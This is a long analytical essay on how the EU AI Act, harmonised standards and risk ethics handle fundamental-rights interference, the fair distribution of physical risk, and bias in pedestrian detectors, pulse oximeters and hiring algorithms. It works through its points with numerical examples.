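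Risks to rights differ from risks of injury because the main uncertainty may be about the law rather than about events. Everyone can know exactly what the program does and still disagree about whether it is lawful. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave regard fundamental rights as moral boundaries rather than things that can suffer damage. As Malgieri and Santos read them, a "risk to a right" is uncertainty about whether some conduct amounts to a violation, and the right response is precaution. The agency's lawyers might estimate a 30% chance of losing in court, but this is not comparable to a 30% injury rate. If the court finds that no law allows the agency to search bank records, the agency has violated the rights of everyone it screened, however accurate the program was.

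Severity is difficult to assess because rights have no common unit. Money works reasonably well for property, but not for freedom of expression, and the Commission's own impact assessment for the AI Act concluded that nobody could put the effects on fundamental rights into monetary terms. Courts do sometimes award compensation, as in *Bindl v Commission*, cited by Gasiola and colleagues, where an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that award compensates one person for one unlawful act, and a provider can't use it to work out how many such transfers are as bad as a suspended benefit. Severity also depends on whose point of view the assessor takes, since three months without payments may be a nuisance to a claimant with savings but lead to eviction for one without.

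Many methods therefore rank severity in levels, such as low, medium, high and very high. MediaLaws' *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes one tool, FRIAct, that scores severity and probability for each right in the EU Charter. Ranks help an assessor decide what to deal with first, but multiplying them can mislead. If a suspension has severity 4 and probability 1, and a request for documents has severity 2 and probability 3, the products are 4 and 6, so the request looks like the greater risk. If the assessor numbers the same four severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, the products become 8 and 6, and the suspension looks worse, even though the effects on claimants are the same.

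Adding the harms together causes further trouble. The usual formula for expected risk is

Expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*),

where *P*(*E*) is the probability of each harmful event and *s*(*E*) its severity. Over a year, 1,000 requests with a severity of 1 contribute as much to the total as 50 suspensions with a severity of 20. A redesign that ended the requests but suspended 100 people instead of 50 would leave the total unchanged. Individual rights exist largely to prevent bargains of this kind, in which a few people pay heavily so that many can avoid an inconvenience.

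In physical safety, engineers compare total risks and also set a maximum risk for any one person. A provider could likewise report the worst outcome for an individual separately. But it can't ignore small interferences. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only slightly but may do serious harm together. In the welfare case, people in need might stop claiming benefits because they expect an investigation, and that harm wouldn't appear in any flagged claimant's score.

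### When is an interference acceptable?

FRA's *Article 52* page sets out the EU Charter's own test for limits on rights. A law must provide for the limit, and the limit must respect the essence of the right. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and it must genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights.

The agency using the fraud detector therefore needs a law allowing it to search the records. It must also show that less intrusive checks, such as random audits, would not be enough, and that preventing fraud is important enough to justify the intrusion. If the agency left claimants with no way to challenge a suspension, it would probably destroy the essence of their right to an effective remedy, however much money it saved. A provider that recorded this as a severe but unlikely harm would be using the wrong method, because a low probability can't make such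 a violation acceptable. Some Charter rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions.

The necessity test resembles an engineer's search for a safer design, since both compare the system with an alternative. But cost plays a different role than it does under ALARP. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine operator's economic interest could not by itself justify a potentially serious interference with a person's rights. A provider therefore can't assume that a cost argument accepted for a machine guard will also be accepted for privacy. The ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, considers it unclear how to balance innovation against fundamental rights under the Act.

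In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) conclude that standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and only a judge can establish them. They also object to numerical limits, because a threshold for discrimination would imply that some discrimination is permissible.

### What judges already measure

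Lawyers have long treated interference with a right as a matter of degree, even though whether the right has been violated is a yes-or-no question. Malgieri and Santos give the example of privacy, where staring at a stranger in a crowd is a slight interference, filming them there is a greater one, and filming them in their living room through an open window is worse still. The Court of Justice also considers degree. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that a court must assess certain limits on privacy by "measuring the seriousness of the interference" and checking that the public interest is important enough to match. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that only the fight against serious crime could justify a law requiring the retention of traffic and location data.

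These cases are good evidence that severity can be graded, but it is harder to say what the grades depend on. Malgieri and Santos complain that existing methods define severity by synonyms such as "gravity" and "intensity". Yeung and Bygrave suggest culpability, the number of people affected, and magnitude (reading five years of diaries is a greater interference than reading one private letter). Malgieri and Santos reject culpability, which they consider more relevant to punishment, and propose measures that combine objective effects with how individuals, groups and society perceive the interference.

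Judges use severity differently from engineers, who multiply it by probability and compare the result with a limit. Judges ask whether the reason for interfering with a right is good enough, and the more serious the interference, the better the reason must be.

Gasiola and colleagues propose a "severity-first" method that is closer to what judges do. It considers first how badly a system could interfere with rights, and only then how probable that is. They argue that the Act already works this way. For example, with some exceptions, it bans police from using real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public spaces, whatever the probability of harm in a particular case. Under this method, the provider of the fraud detector would deal with the suspensions before the document requests, even though the requests are 20 times as common. If the program violated the core of a right, the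 provider could not proceed.

This largely answers the objection that some rights allow no trade-off, provided that somebody can recognise the core of a right. But the evidence for it comes mainly from how legislators sorted AI uses into categories, and they made those choices in public and can defend them to voters. A company that judges the residual risk of its own product has no such mandate and wants to sell the product. Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the method to providers and deployers could let them classify their systems as less risky than they are.

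The best argument for assessing rights in advance is that courts usually act too late. A judge can order the agency to repay a suspended benefit, but can't undo an eviction. A rough assessment might have shown that the program mistakes irregular income for fraud, and an official could then have checked those cases before the agency stopped any payments. The Council of Europe's methodology for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law lists factors that affect the probability of harm, including known legacies of discrimination where the system will operate. An assessor can act on evidence of such a legacy without calculating a probability.

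It is too early to know how many harms such assessments will prevent under the AI Act, because its main duties for benefits systems begin only in December 2027. *The European Union's AI Act*, a critical chapter on the Act's concepts and legal design, finds "good reasons for skepticism" about whether the Act will protect people effectively.

A standard can also require a company to justify an interference with a fundamental right without setting how much interference is acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell support this more modest role. They think a standard can specify how to run an assessment, define measures that make companies' results comparable, and help companies disclose what users, regulators and judges need to know. The fraud detector's provider would then have to publish how often the detector wrongly flags people and justify that rate, and a court could disagree.

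### Annex C and Article 27

JTC 21's draft similarly lets providers set the acceptable level of risk. Annex C, "Fundamental rights considerations", is about five pages long in the May 2026 draft, but the free sample from CEN-CENELEC includes only its headings. After a general introduction, one part covers "Variation in fundamental rights protection" and the longest covers "Establishing risk acceptability criteria for fundamental rights interferences".

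The word "interferences" suggests that the committee treats interference with rights as a matter of degree, as Malgieri and Santos recommend. The draft also adopts the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes any infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provider therefore needs to grade interferences before the sale and recognise violations afterwards. An early draft of the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, referred readers to an Annex F of the risk management standard for the "scope and strength" of rights. The May 2026 draft has no Annex F, so Annex C may now cover that subject. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the risk management draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people, who would include many welfare claimants.

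Like Annex D, Annex C is only informative. If it includes advice never to offset a wrongful suspension against savings in public money, a provider could ignore that advice and still conform, unless clause 4.4 rules out the offset.

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. As Gornet and Maxwell explain, the assessment lists the people and groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and the measures against those risks, including human oversight.

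| | prEN 18228 and Annex C | Article 27 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The provider | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some deployers in credit and insurance |
| What they assess | A product and its intended purpose | The use of a system by one organisation |
| Legal force | Voluntary standard; Annex C is guidance | Legal duty |
| Acceptable level of risk | The provider sets the criteria | Not specified |

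The agency is better placed than the provider to judge proportionality. Wrongly flagging 1 in 200 claimants may be tolerable if it leads to a phone call, but not if it stops their income. Only the agency knows which will happen and which law it is relying on. But it needs the provider's error rates to judge this, so neither's assessment can replace the other's.

Article 27 also leaves large gaps. Its duty covers only a narrow class of deployers (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). It does not apply to an ordinary private company that uses a hiring program, so rejected applicants have to rely on the provider's assessment, which the provider made without knowing how that employer would use the scores. The article also does not require the deployer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

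The method is also unsettled. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements for a model template. Mantelero's earlier work relied on experts to place risks within ranges rather than measure them precisely. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission for detailed guidelines to accompany its official questionnaire and for clarity about which private companies must carry out an assessment. It also suggested a public consultation so that the questionnaire would reflect a broad range of perspectives. An agency that lacks such input could complete the form without learning how a three-month suspension affects a family.

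Neither document answers the objection that proportionality is for courts to decide. If the Commission cites prEN 18228, systems that comply with the standard will be presumed to conform to whichever of Article 9's requirements on rights it covers. If harmonised standards do too little to address fundamental rights, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" of its own, but those would still be general rules, written before anyone knew the facts of a particular case.

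The presumption also covers only the AI Act, not the Charter. A claimant can still ask a court to rule that the agency's searches were disproportionate, and the provider's conformity with the standard would not make those searches lawful.

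## Who should bear the risk that remains?

Even a machine that meets a strict limit on total harm can leave most of its remaining physical risk to a few people. Suppose a city of one million people has to choose between two designs of driverless bus. Under design A, every resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of dying in a collision with a bus. Under design B, the risk for 990,000 residents is only 1 in 500,000. But for the other 10,000, who use wheelchairs, it is 1 in 2,000, because the sensors often fail to recognise them. The expected deaths per year are:

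Design A: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

Design B: 990,000 × 1/500,000 + 10,000 × 1/2,000 ≈ 2 + 5 = 7

Design B causes seven deaths a year, three fewer than design A, and exposes 99% of residents to a fifth of the risk they would face under design A. But about five of the seven deaths are among wheelchair users, who make up the other 1%, and each of them faces 250 times the risk of other residents. The main ethical rules for dividing risk give different answers about which design is better.

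| Rule | Preferred design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | B | 7 deaths instead of 10 |
| Equal risk | A | Every resident faces the same risk |
| Protecting the worst off | A | The highest risk anyone faces is 1 in 100,000, not 1 in 2,000 |
| Cap on individual risk | Depends on the cap | A cap of 1 in 10,000 excludes B, but a cap of 1 in 1,000 allows both |
| Consent | Depends on who agrees | Wheelchair users have good reason to refuse B, and everyone else has reason to prefer it |

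The two caps in the table are HSE's upper limits for the public and for workers. If the 10,000 people were bus company staff instead of wheelchair users, both designs would pass, and the city could choose B for its lower total.

Consent is the hardest rule to apply. If every resident had to agree, any one of them could veto both buses. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) warns that such vetoes would create "a society of stalemates", because even driving a car or heating a house with coal adds slightly to other people's risks. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know which group they belonged to. Such a resident would have a 1 in 143,000 chance of dying under design B, compared with 1 in 100,000 under design A. Someone who wanted the best odds would choose B, while someone who mainly feared ending up in the worst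 position would choose A. Hansson objects that nobody has shown that people who use such different rules would reach agreement.

Design B would be easier to defend if the city could choose a new group of 10,000 people by lottery every year to bear the extra risk, since everyone would then face a lower risk than under design A. But the extra risk from a machine usually depends on a person's body, age or address, so the same people bear it every year. Over 40 years, a wheelchair user would have about a 2% chance of being killed under design B, compared with 0.04% under design A.

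### When is it fair to expose someone to risk?

A conventional risk analyst adds up a technology's risks and benefits for everyone and accepts the technology if the benefits are greater. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objects that this disregards individuals, because a large enough gain for some people can justify any risk to others. He contrasts this approach with mainstream economics, which does not let one person's gain outweigh another's loss without consent. Together, the two approaches disadvantage poor people, who can't refuse the pollution from a factory that makes their rich neighbours richer, even though those neighbours can refuse to share their money.

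Hansson's most difficult example is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which exposes 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each. The first option means 0.9 expected deaths and the second means 10. Minimising deaths would mean sending the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to do so because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Refusing would mean about nine more expected deaths, which many people would consider too many. The example is a more convincing argument that the division of risk matters than that the manager should release the gas.

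Hansson's own criterion starts from a right not to have other people put one's health or property at risk, and he looks for the conditions that override it. A gain to somebody else that exceeds the exposed person's loss isn't enough, because that would permit the factory's pollution. But if the exposed person had to gain from each risk herself, a pedestrian could stop all traffic, since she gets nothing out of a stranger's journey. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Two drivers may endanger each other because both benefit from the freedom to drive. People can also exchange different risks, for example when each lives near a factory that makes something the other uses.

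A society could meet this condition and still give one class of workers all the dangerous jobs, as long as those workers were slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Wheelchair users may well benefit from driverless buses, even from design B. But they would have a strong case that the system was not equitable, because they would bear most of the danger and get no more of the benefit than anyone else.

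Hansson calls this criterion preliminary, and the word "equitable" doesn't specify how unequal the risks may be or whether free bus travel could make up for a higher chance of death. But under this criterion, a company must justify exposing these particular people to the risk, even if the total risk is low.

### Passengers, pedestrians and operators

Hansson and the philosopher Hélène Hermansson also developed a model that helps analysts ask such questions about a real product. The analyst first identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. The analyst then examines the relations between these parties, for example whether the exposed people know about the risk and have a say in it, and whether the decision-maker profits from other people's exposure. One person can have several roles. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) presents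 a three-step method in which the analyst looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles, then weighs risks and benefits for each individual and studies how they are distributed.

| Robotaxis | Exposed to physical risk? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Yes | Yes, from the ride | Whether to ride |
| Operator | No | Yes, from the fares | Software, speeds and routes |
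| Pedestrians and cyclists | Yes | If the streets become safer, or if they also ride | Hardly at all |
| Government | No | Indirectly | Whether to permit the service |

Robotaxi passengers choose the risk, benefit from it and are exposed to it, much like someone who chooses to ski. The operator's position is the problematic one, because the operator decides and benefits while other people are exposed. Pedestrians are exposed without making the decision or receiving the benefit. They can vote for a government that regulates robotaxis, but they can avoid the cars only by staying away from the streets.

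This doesn't mean that robotaxis are unfair to pedestrians, who would gain a great deal if the cars replaced more dangerous human drivers. But a low total number of deaths does not prove that pedestrians gain. Imagine that human taxi drivers in a city cause an average of one death a year, with passengers accounting for 0.6 and pedestrians for 0.4. Robotaxis halve the total to 0.5, with passengers accounting for 0.05 and pedestrians for 0.45. Pedestrians are then 12.5% more likely to be killed than before, even though total deaths have fallen. Britain's draft principle against disproportionate increases in risk to any group of road users addresses this problem.

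Companies also have a commercial reason to favour passengers over pedestrians, who are not their customers. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites earlier research which found that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs. A manufacturer that wants to sell to them therefore has a reason to program its cars to protect them this way.

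### How a car can weigh other people's risk

Geisslinger and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich wrote software intended to divide risk fairly. A self-driving car has to choose a trajectory (a path and a speed for the next few seconds) several times a second. Their planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each would create for every nearby road user.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain the prediction is. Harm is a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers derived from American crash data. It depends on factors such as the masses, the speeds, the angle of impact and whether a vehicle protects the person. The researchers left out age and sex because they did not want some lives to count more than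 others.

Pedestrians are already at a disadvantage in a crash with a car because they are much lighter. In the planner's model, the change in a road user's speed depends on the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A planner that considered only its own passengers would therefore put little weight on avoiding such a collision.

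The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It may exceed this limit only if every available trajectory does so. If overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, for example, the car must stay behind. Among the trajectories that remain, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If no trajectory is acceptable, it ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. The cost of risk is

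Risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average gap in risk + *w*₃ × worst possible harm − *w*₁ × responsibility discount,

where the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ determine how much each principle counts. The first term follows the rule of least total harm. The second compares the risks of every pair of road users, so it favours equality. The third is based on John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst off, and considers how badly a collision could injure somebody, however unlikely the collision is.

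Under the formula, the choice between the two buses depends on the weights. The researchers designed it for single manoeuvres, but the arithmetic is the same. Average risk is 10 in a million under design A and about 7 in a million under design B. The average gap in risk between two residents is zero under A and about 9.9 in a million under B. With equal weights, these two terms add up to 10 for A and 16.9 for B, so A scores better. If equality has less than about 30% of the weight given to average risk, B scores better. The third term makes no difference, because either bus can kill someone. It protects people from the worst injuries rather than from the highest risks, so it would not help the wheelchair users.

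The responsibility discount reduces the weight of risks to people who helped to create them, such as a driver who runs a red light, but never to zero. Motorists always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic than bicycles do. The researchers hope the discount will discourage people from stepping in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop. They also acknowledge that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. Children are a more common difficulty, because a planner that ignores age would discount the risk to a five-year-old who chases a ball into the road as if she were an adult breaking the rules.

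The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations designed by hand. They compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk. Since most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner gave its own passengers about the same protection as the selfish one, while greatly reducing the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Those two groups still faced higher risks than people in cars.

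In the simulated collisions, however, the total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and the selfish planner. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The experiment shows that the software divides *estimated* risk as its designers intended, but not that fewer pedestrians would be hurt. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car, so the researchers had to leave out the responsibility discount.

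For the simulations, the researchers gave all the principles equal weight, but only as an example. They want society to agree on the weights and on the maximum acceptable risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) later presented a planner that can switch between minimising the risk to its own car and minimising the risk to other road users. This makes the choices easier to compare, but somebody still has to make them. If a company sets the weights privately, it is deciding how much risk pedestrians should accept for the sake of its passengers.

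### Crash dilemmas and everyday margins

Public debate about self-driving cars has often focused on dilemmas in which a car must hit one person or another. In 2017, an ethics commission advising Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, automated driving is justifiable only if it causes less harm than human driving, and protecting people comes before protecting animals or property. If a crash is unavoidable, the software must not choose victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It must not offset one victim against another, although the commission thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. People who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not. The commission also held that engineers cannot reduce true dilemmas to a general rule in advance.

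The ban on offsetting victims is compatible with the permission to reduce injuries, despite their apparent conflict, if the software reduces everybody's risk before anyone knows who the victims might be. Design B does not meet that condition, because anyone can predict that most of the victims will be wheelchair users.

A common objection to the debate is that such dilemmas are rare, while cars distribute risk all the time through their speed and the distance they keep. Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists 10 million times a year. If it leaves one metre of space instead of one and a half, and this raises the chance of a collision from 1 in 10 million to 3 in 10 million, it will hit two more cyclists a year, even if none of its cars ever faces a dilemma. The passengers save a few seconds each time, and the cyclists bear the extra risk.

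Geisslinger and colleagues take a similar view. They follow a European Commission expert group that treats dilemmas as a limiting case of ordinary risk management. They also point out that authorities already decide such questions indirectly when they set speed limits and safe distances, which involves balancing the risk to road users against the flow of traffic. Everyday margins are also a more practical subject for a standard, because an assessor can measure how much space a car leaves when it passes a cyclist but would struggle to test whom it would hit in a crash that may never happen. The German rules remain useful as limits on what the software may take into account.

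### Whom do the cameras miss?

A planner can be fair only to people the car has detected. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets of vehicle camera pictures. Two people labelled the pedestrians by sex and as adults or children. One dataset, from the United States, also had labels for skin tone. The test included only pedestrians who were reasonably large in the image and hardly hidden, so it was easier than many situations on a real road.

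On average, the detectors missed a 20.14% higher proportion of children than of adults. The gaps between men and women (1.19%) and between people with lighter and darker skin (0.44%) were small, but women were harder to detect than men at night. In some conditions, such as brighter images, the detectors became both more accurate and fairer, which suggests that a manufacturer needn't always choose between accuracy and fairness.

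The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), which compares how well detectors find pedestrians in different postures and with different amounts of their bodies hidden, cites an earlier study in which detectors missed people with darker skin more often. Li and colleagues note that the earlier study used only one dataset and two detectors not designed specifically for pedestrians. Neither result applies directly to a robotaxi, which can combine many successive images with radar or laser measurements. The gap between children and adults is more worrying because it was much larger and children are less able to keep out of a car's way.

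An overall accuracy limit can hide such a gap. Suppose a standard allows a camera to miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and 5% of the pedestrians in its view are children. A camera that missed 1 adult in 2,000 and 1 child in 100 would have an overall miss rate of 0.975 in 1,000. It would pass, although it missed children 20 times as often as adults.

### Oximeters and skin tone

Pulse oximeters provide much better evidence of unequal safety, because researchers can compare their readings with blood tests. An oximeter is a clip that shines two wavelengths of light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Most are not AI products, but doctors have used them for decades, and a safety standard covers them.

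*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had given to Covid patients to use at home. It compared each of 11,018 readings, from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, with a blood sample taken at the same time. The study measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas earlier studies had often used ethnicity as a stand-in.

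All five oximeter models gave higher readings for darker skin. The average difference was only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, but it made the oximeters much more likely to miss low oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. The NHS had told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, the reading was above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for lighter skin, depending on the model, and 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin. For any one model, these falsely reassuring readings were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common for darker skin. Patients with darker skin also had fewer false alarms.

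The patients were all critically ill, and poor blood flow to the fingers makes the bias worse, so the gap may be smaller among people at home. The choice of model also matters. The best model missed low oxygen less often in patients with darker skin than the worst model did in patients with lighter skin. However, the models that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms.

The edition of the international standard in force during the study did not catch this problem. It required observations from only ten people and had no requirement on skin tone. It also measured accuracy with a single number, the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the reading and the blood test. That number combines random error with any consistent bias:

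Root mean square error = √(random error² + bias²)

Suppose a patient's true oxygen level is 92%, and an oximeter's random errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 2 points. If the oximeter has no bias, its root mean square error is 2 points, and about 16% of its readings will be above 94%. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, the root mean square error rises only to 2.5 points, but about 40% of readings will be above 94%. A manufacturer could therefore meet a limit on total error while its device missed far more emergencies in one group than in another.

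A new edition of the standard, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), came out on 10 April. According to the contents list that DIN provides, it has an annex on "pigmentation differential bias", sample size and study design. Like Annex C of JTC 21's draft on risk management, this annex is only informative.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is also revising its advice. Its 2013 guidance recommended testing on at least ten people, two of them with dark skin. Few companies reported following it. Research described in Sleep Review found that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some companies may have run such tests without mentioning them, but doctors and patients had no way to know.

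In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. It recommends at least 150 participants in three groups by skin tone, with at least a quarter of them in each group, as MedTech Dive reported. It also allows the bias to vary with skin tone by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Martin and colleagues object that this limit is about as large as the biggest difference in their study, and suggest that regulators consider stricter criteria. Under the proposed limit, devices that miss far more cases in patients with darker skin might pass. The guidance is still a draft, and finalising it is only a second-tier priority for the FDA's 2027 financial year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

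The errors also affect other diagnoses. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study of sleep apnea, in which people repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep. Researchers compared oxygen readings with airflow measurements and found that the oxygen readings detected about 20% fewer of the events measured by airflow in Black participants than in white ones. Software that learns from such readings could repeat the error, even if its developers give it no information about race.

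The unequal risk may also be avoidable. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) attribute the bias to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths, and calculate that single-wavelength sources could minimise it. Their result comes from a mathematical model, so companies would still have to test it on patients. If it holds, manufacturers could no longer treat the bias as an unavoidable effect of skin pigmentation.

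### What a standard could require

The most useful first step would be to require separate test results for each group whose physical risk is likely to differ, such as children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin. The results should also describe the errors that matter in use, such as how often an oximeter misses dangerously low oxygen, as well as its average error.

This would make testing more expensive. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets a limit of 1 missed child in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters with children without a miss. If children make up 5% of the pedestrians in ordinary traffic, testers would have to record about 60,000 pedestrian encounters or stage tests with child-sized dummies. Testing every combination of age, skin tone, disability and lighting would be impossible, so a committee has to choose the groups for which there is evidence or a physical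 reason to expect a difference.

A standard should require a minimum level of performance for every group and make companies explain any large gaps that remain. If it simply required equal results, a company could comply by making its product worse for the groups it already serves well. For example, an oximeter altered to miss as many emergencies in white patients as in Black patients would be fairer in one sense but would make nobody safer.

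A cap on individual risk works in a similar way. With a cap of 1 in 10,000 a year, the manufacturer of design B would have to make its buses five times safer for wheelchair users. If it could do so without endangering anyone else, expected deaths would fall from seven a year to three, far fewer than under either original design. The choice between saving lives and sharing risk fairly is sometimes real, but it can also result from accepting the first two designs a company offers. A practical weakness of a cap is that the company must estimate the risk to the most exposed people, which is difficult when deaths are rare.

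People who cannot consent to a risk or avoid it have a claim to extra protection. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether their products are likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but it does not set a stricter limit on risks to these groups. A standard could set one. HSE is stricter about risks to the public than about risks to workers, and a standard for robotaxis could likewise set a lower cap on risks to pedestrians than on risks to passengers. It could require a car to slow down near schools, or wherever its sensor readings are ambiguous.

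If such rules were strict enough to keep robotaxis off the road altogether, pedestrians would remain exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. But within reasonable limits, the main drawback would be slower journeys, which would mostly affect passengers, who chose to ride and who benefit from the service.

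## What must a standard on bias decide?

A car's camera clearly makes an error when it misses a child, so testers can compare its error rates for children and adults. Decisions about people are harder to compare. If a hiring program recommends half of the men who apply but only a third of the women, it may be discriminating, or a larger share of the men may have been qualified. A standard on bias has to define which differences between groups count as unfair before testers can measure them.

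In 2025, Dutch and French equality bodies both found that Facebook's algorithm for showing job adverts was discriminatory. As Napolitano recounts in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026), Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time, and adverts for mechanics to women only 6% of the time, though the adverts did not target either sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms simply look for the people most interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. But an algorithm that follows people's existing interests will also perpetuate the effects of whatever kept women from becoming mechanics in the past.

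Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for possible biases in their data and to detect, prevent and mitigate certain kinds, but it leaves much of the detail to standards, as Davis and Schmidt explain in *Standardised bias?* (2025). A standards committee also can't take a definition of "fairness" from EU law, because the term's legal meaning remains unclear, according to a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026).

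### Four measures of fairness

Suppose a hiring program recommends or rejects each applicant, and its testers can find out who was qualified. In the formulas below, *R* means the program recommends an applicant, *Q* means the applicant is qualified, and *A* and *B* are two groups, such as men and women. *P*(*R* ∣ *Q*, *A*) is the probability that the program recommends an applicant, given that the applicant is qualified and belongs to group *A*.

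| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants the program recommends | *P*(*R* ∣ *A*) = *P*(*R* ∣ *B*) |
| Equal opportunity | The share of qualified applicants it recommends | *P*(*R* ∣ *Q*, *A*) = *P*(*R* ∣ *Q*, *B*) |
| Predictive equality | The share of unqualified applicants it recommends by mistake | *P*(*R* ∣ not *Q*, *A*) = *P*(*R* ∣ not *Q*, *B*) |
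| Predictive parity | The share of recommended applicants who are qualified | *P*(*Q* ∣ *R*, *A*) = *P*(*Q* ∣ *R*, *B*) |

Each measure addresses a reasonable complaint. Demographic parity appeals to people who think that differences in qualifications mostly reflect past discrimination. Equal opportunity ensures that qualified applicants from one group are not overlooked more often than those from another. Predictive equality gives unqualified applicants from every group the same chance of being recommended by mistake. Predictive parity matters to employers, who want recommendations to be equally reliable for every group. It also matters to applicants, because employers may stop trusting recommendations for a group if they often turn out to be wrong.

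### Why the measures conflict

A program usually can't satisfy all four measures if one group has a larger share of qualified applicants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict from an equation that holds for any group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of applicants in the group who are qualified.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified.
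- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the program rejects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the program recommends.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of *N* applicants, *pN* are qualified, and the program recommends (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every qualified person it recommends, it recommends (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of unqualified people it recommends. Dividing that by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives the false positive rate.

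Predictive parity requires the same PPV in both groups, and equal opportunity requires the same FNR. If both hold but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless every applicant the program recommends is qualified. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
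|---|---|---|
| Qualified, recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 760 |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A qualified applicant has a 20% chance of rejection in either group, but the program is four times as likely to recommend an unqualified applicant from group A as one from group B. Among rejected applicants, 100 of 500 in group A were qualified (20%), compared with 40 of 800 in group B (5%). An applicant who knows only that the program rejected her therefore has more reason to ask for a second look if she is in group A, even though the program recommends applicants from that group far more often.

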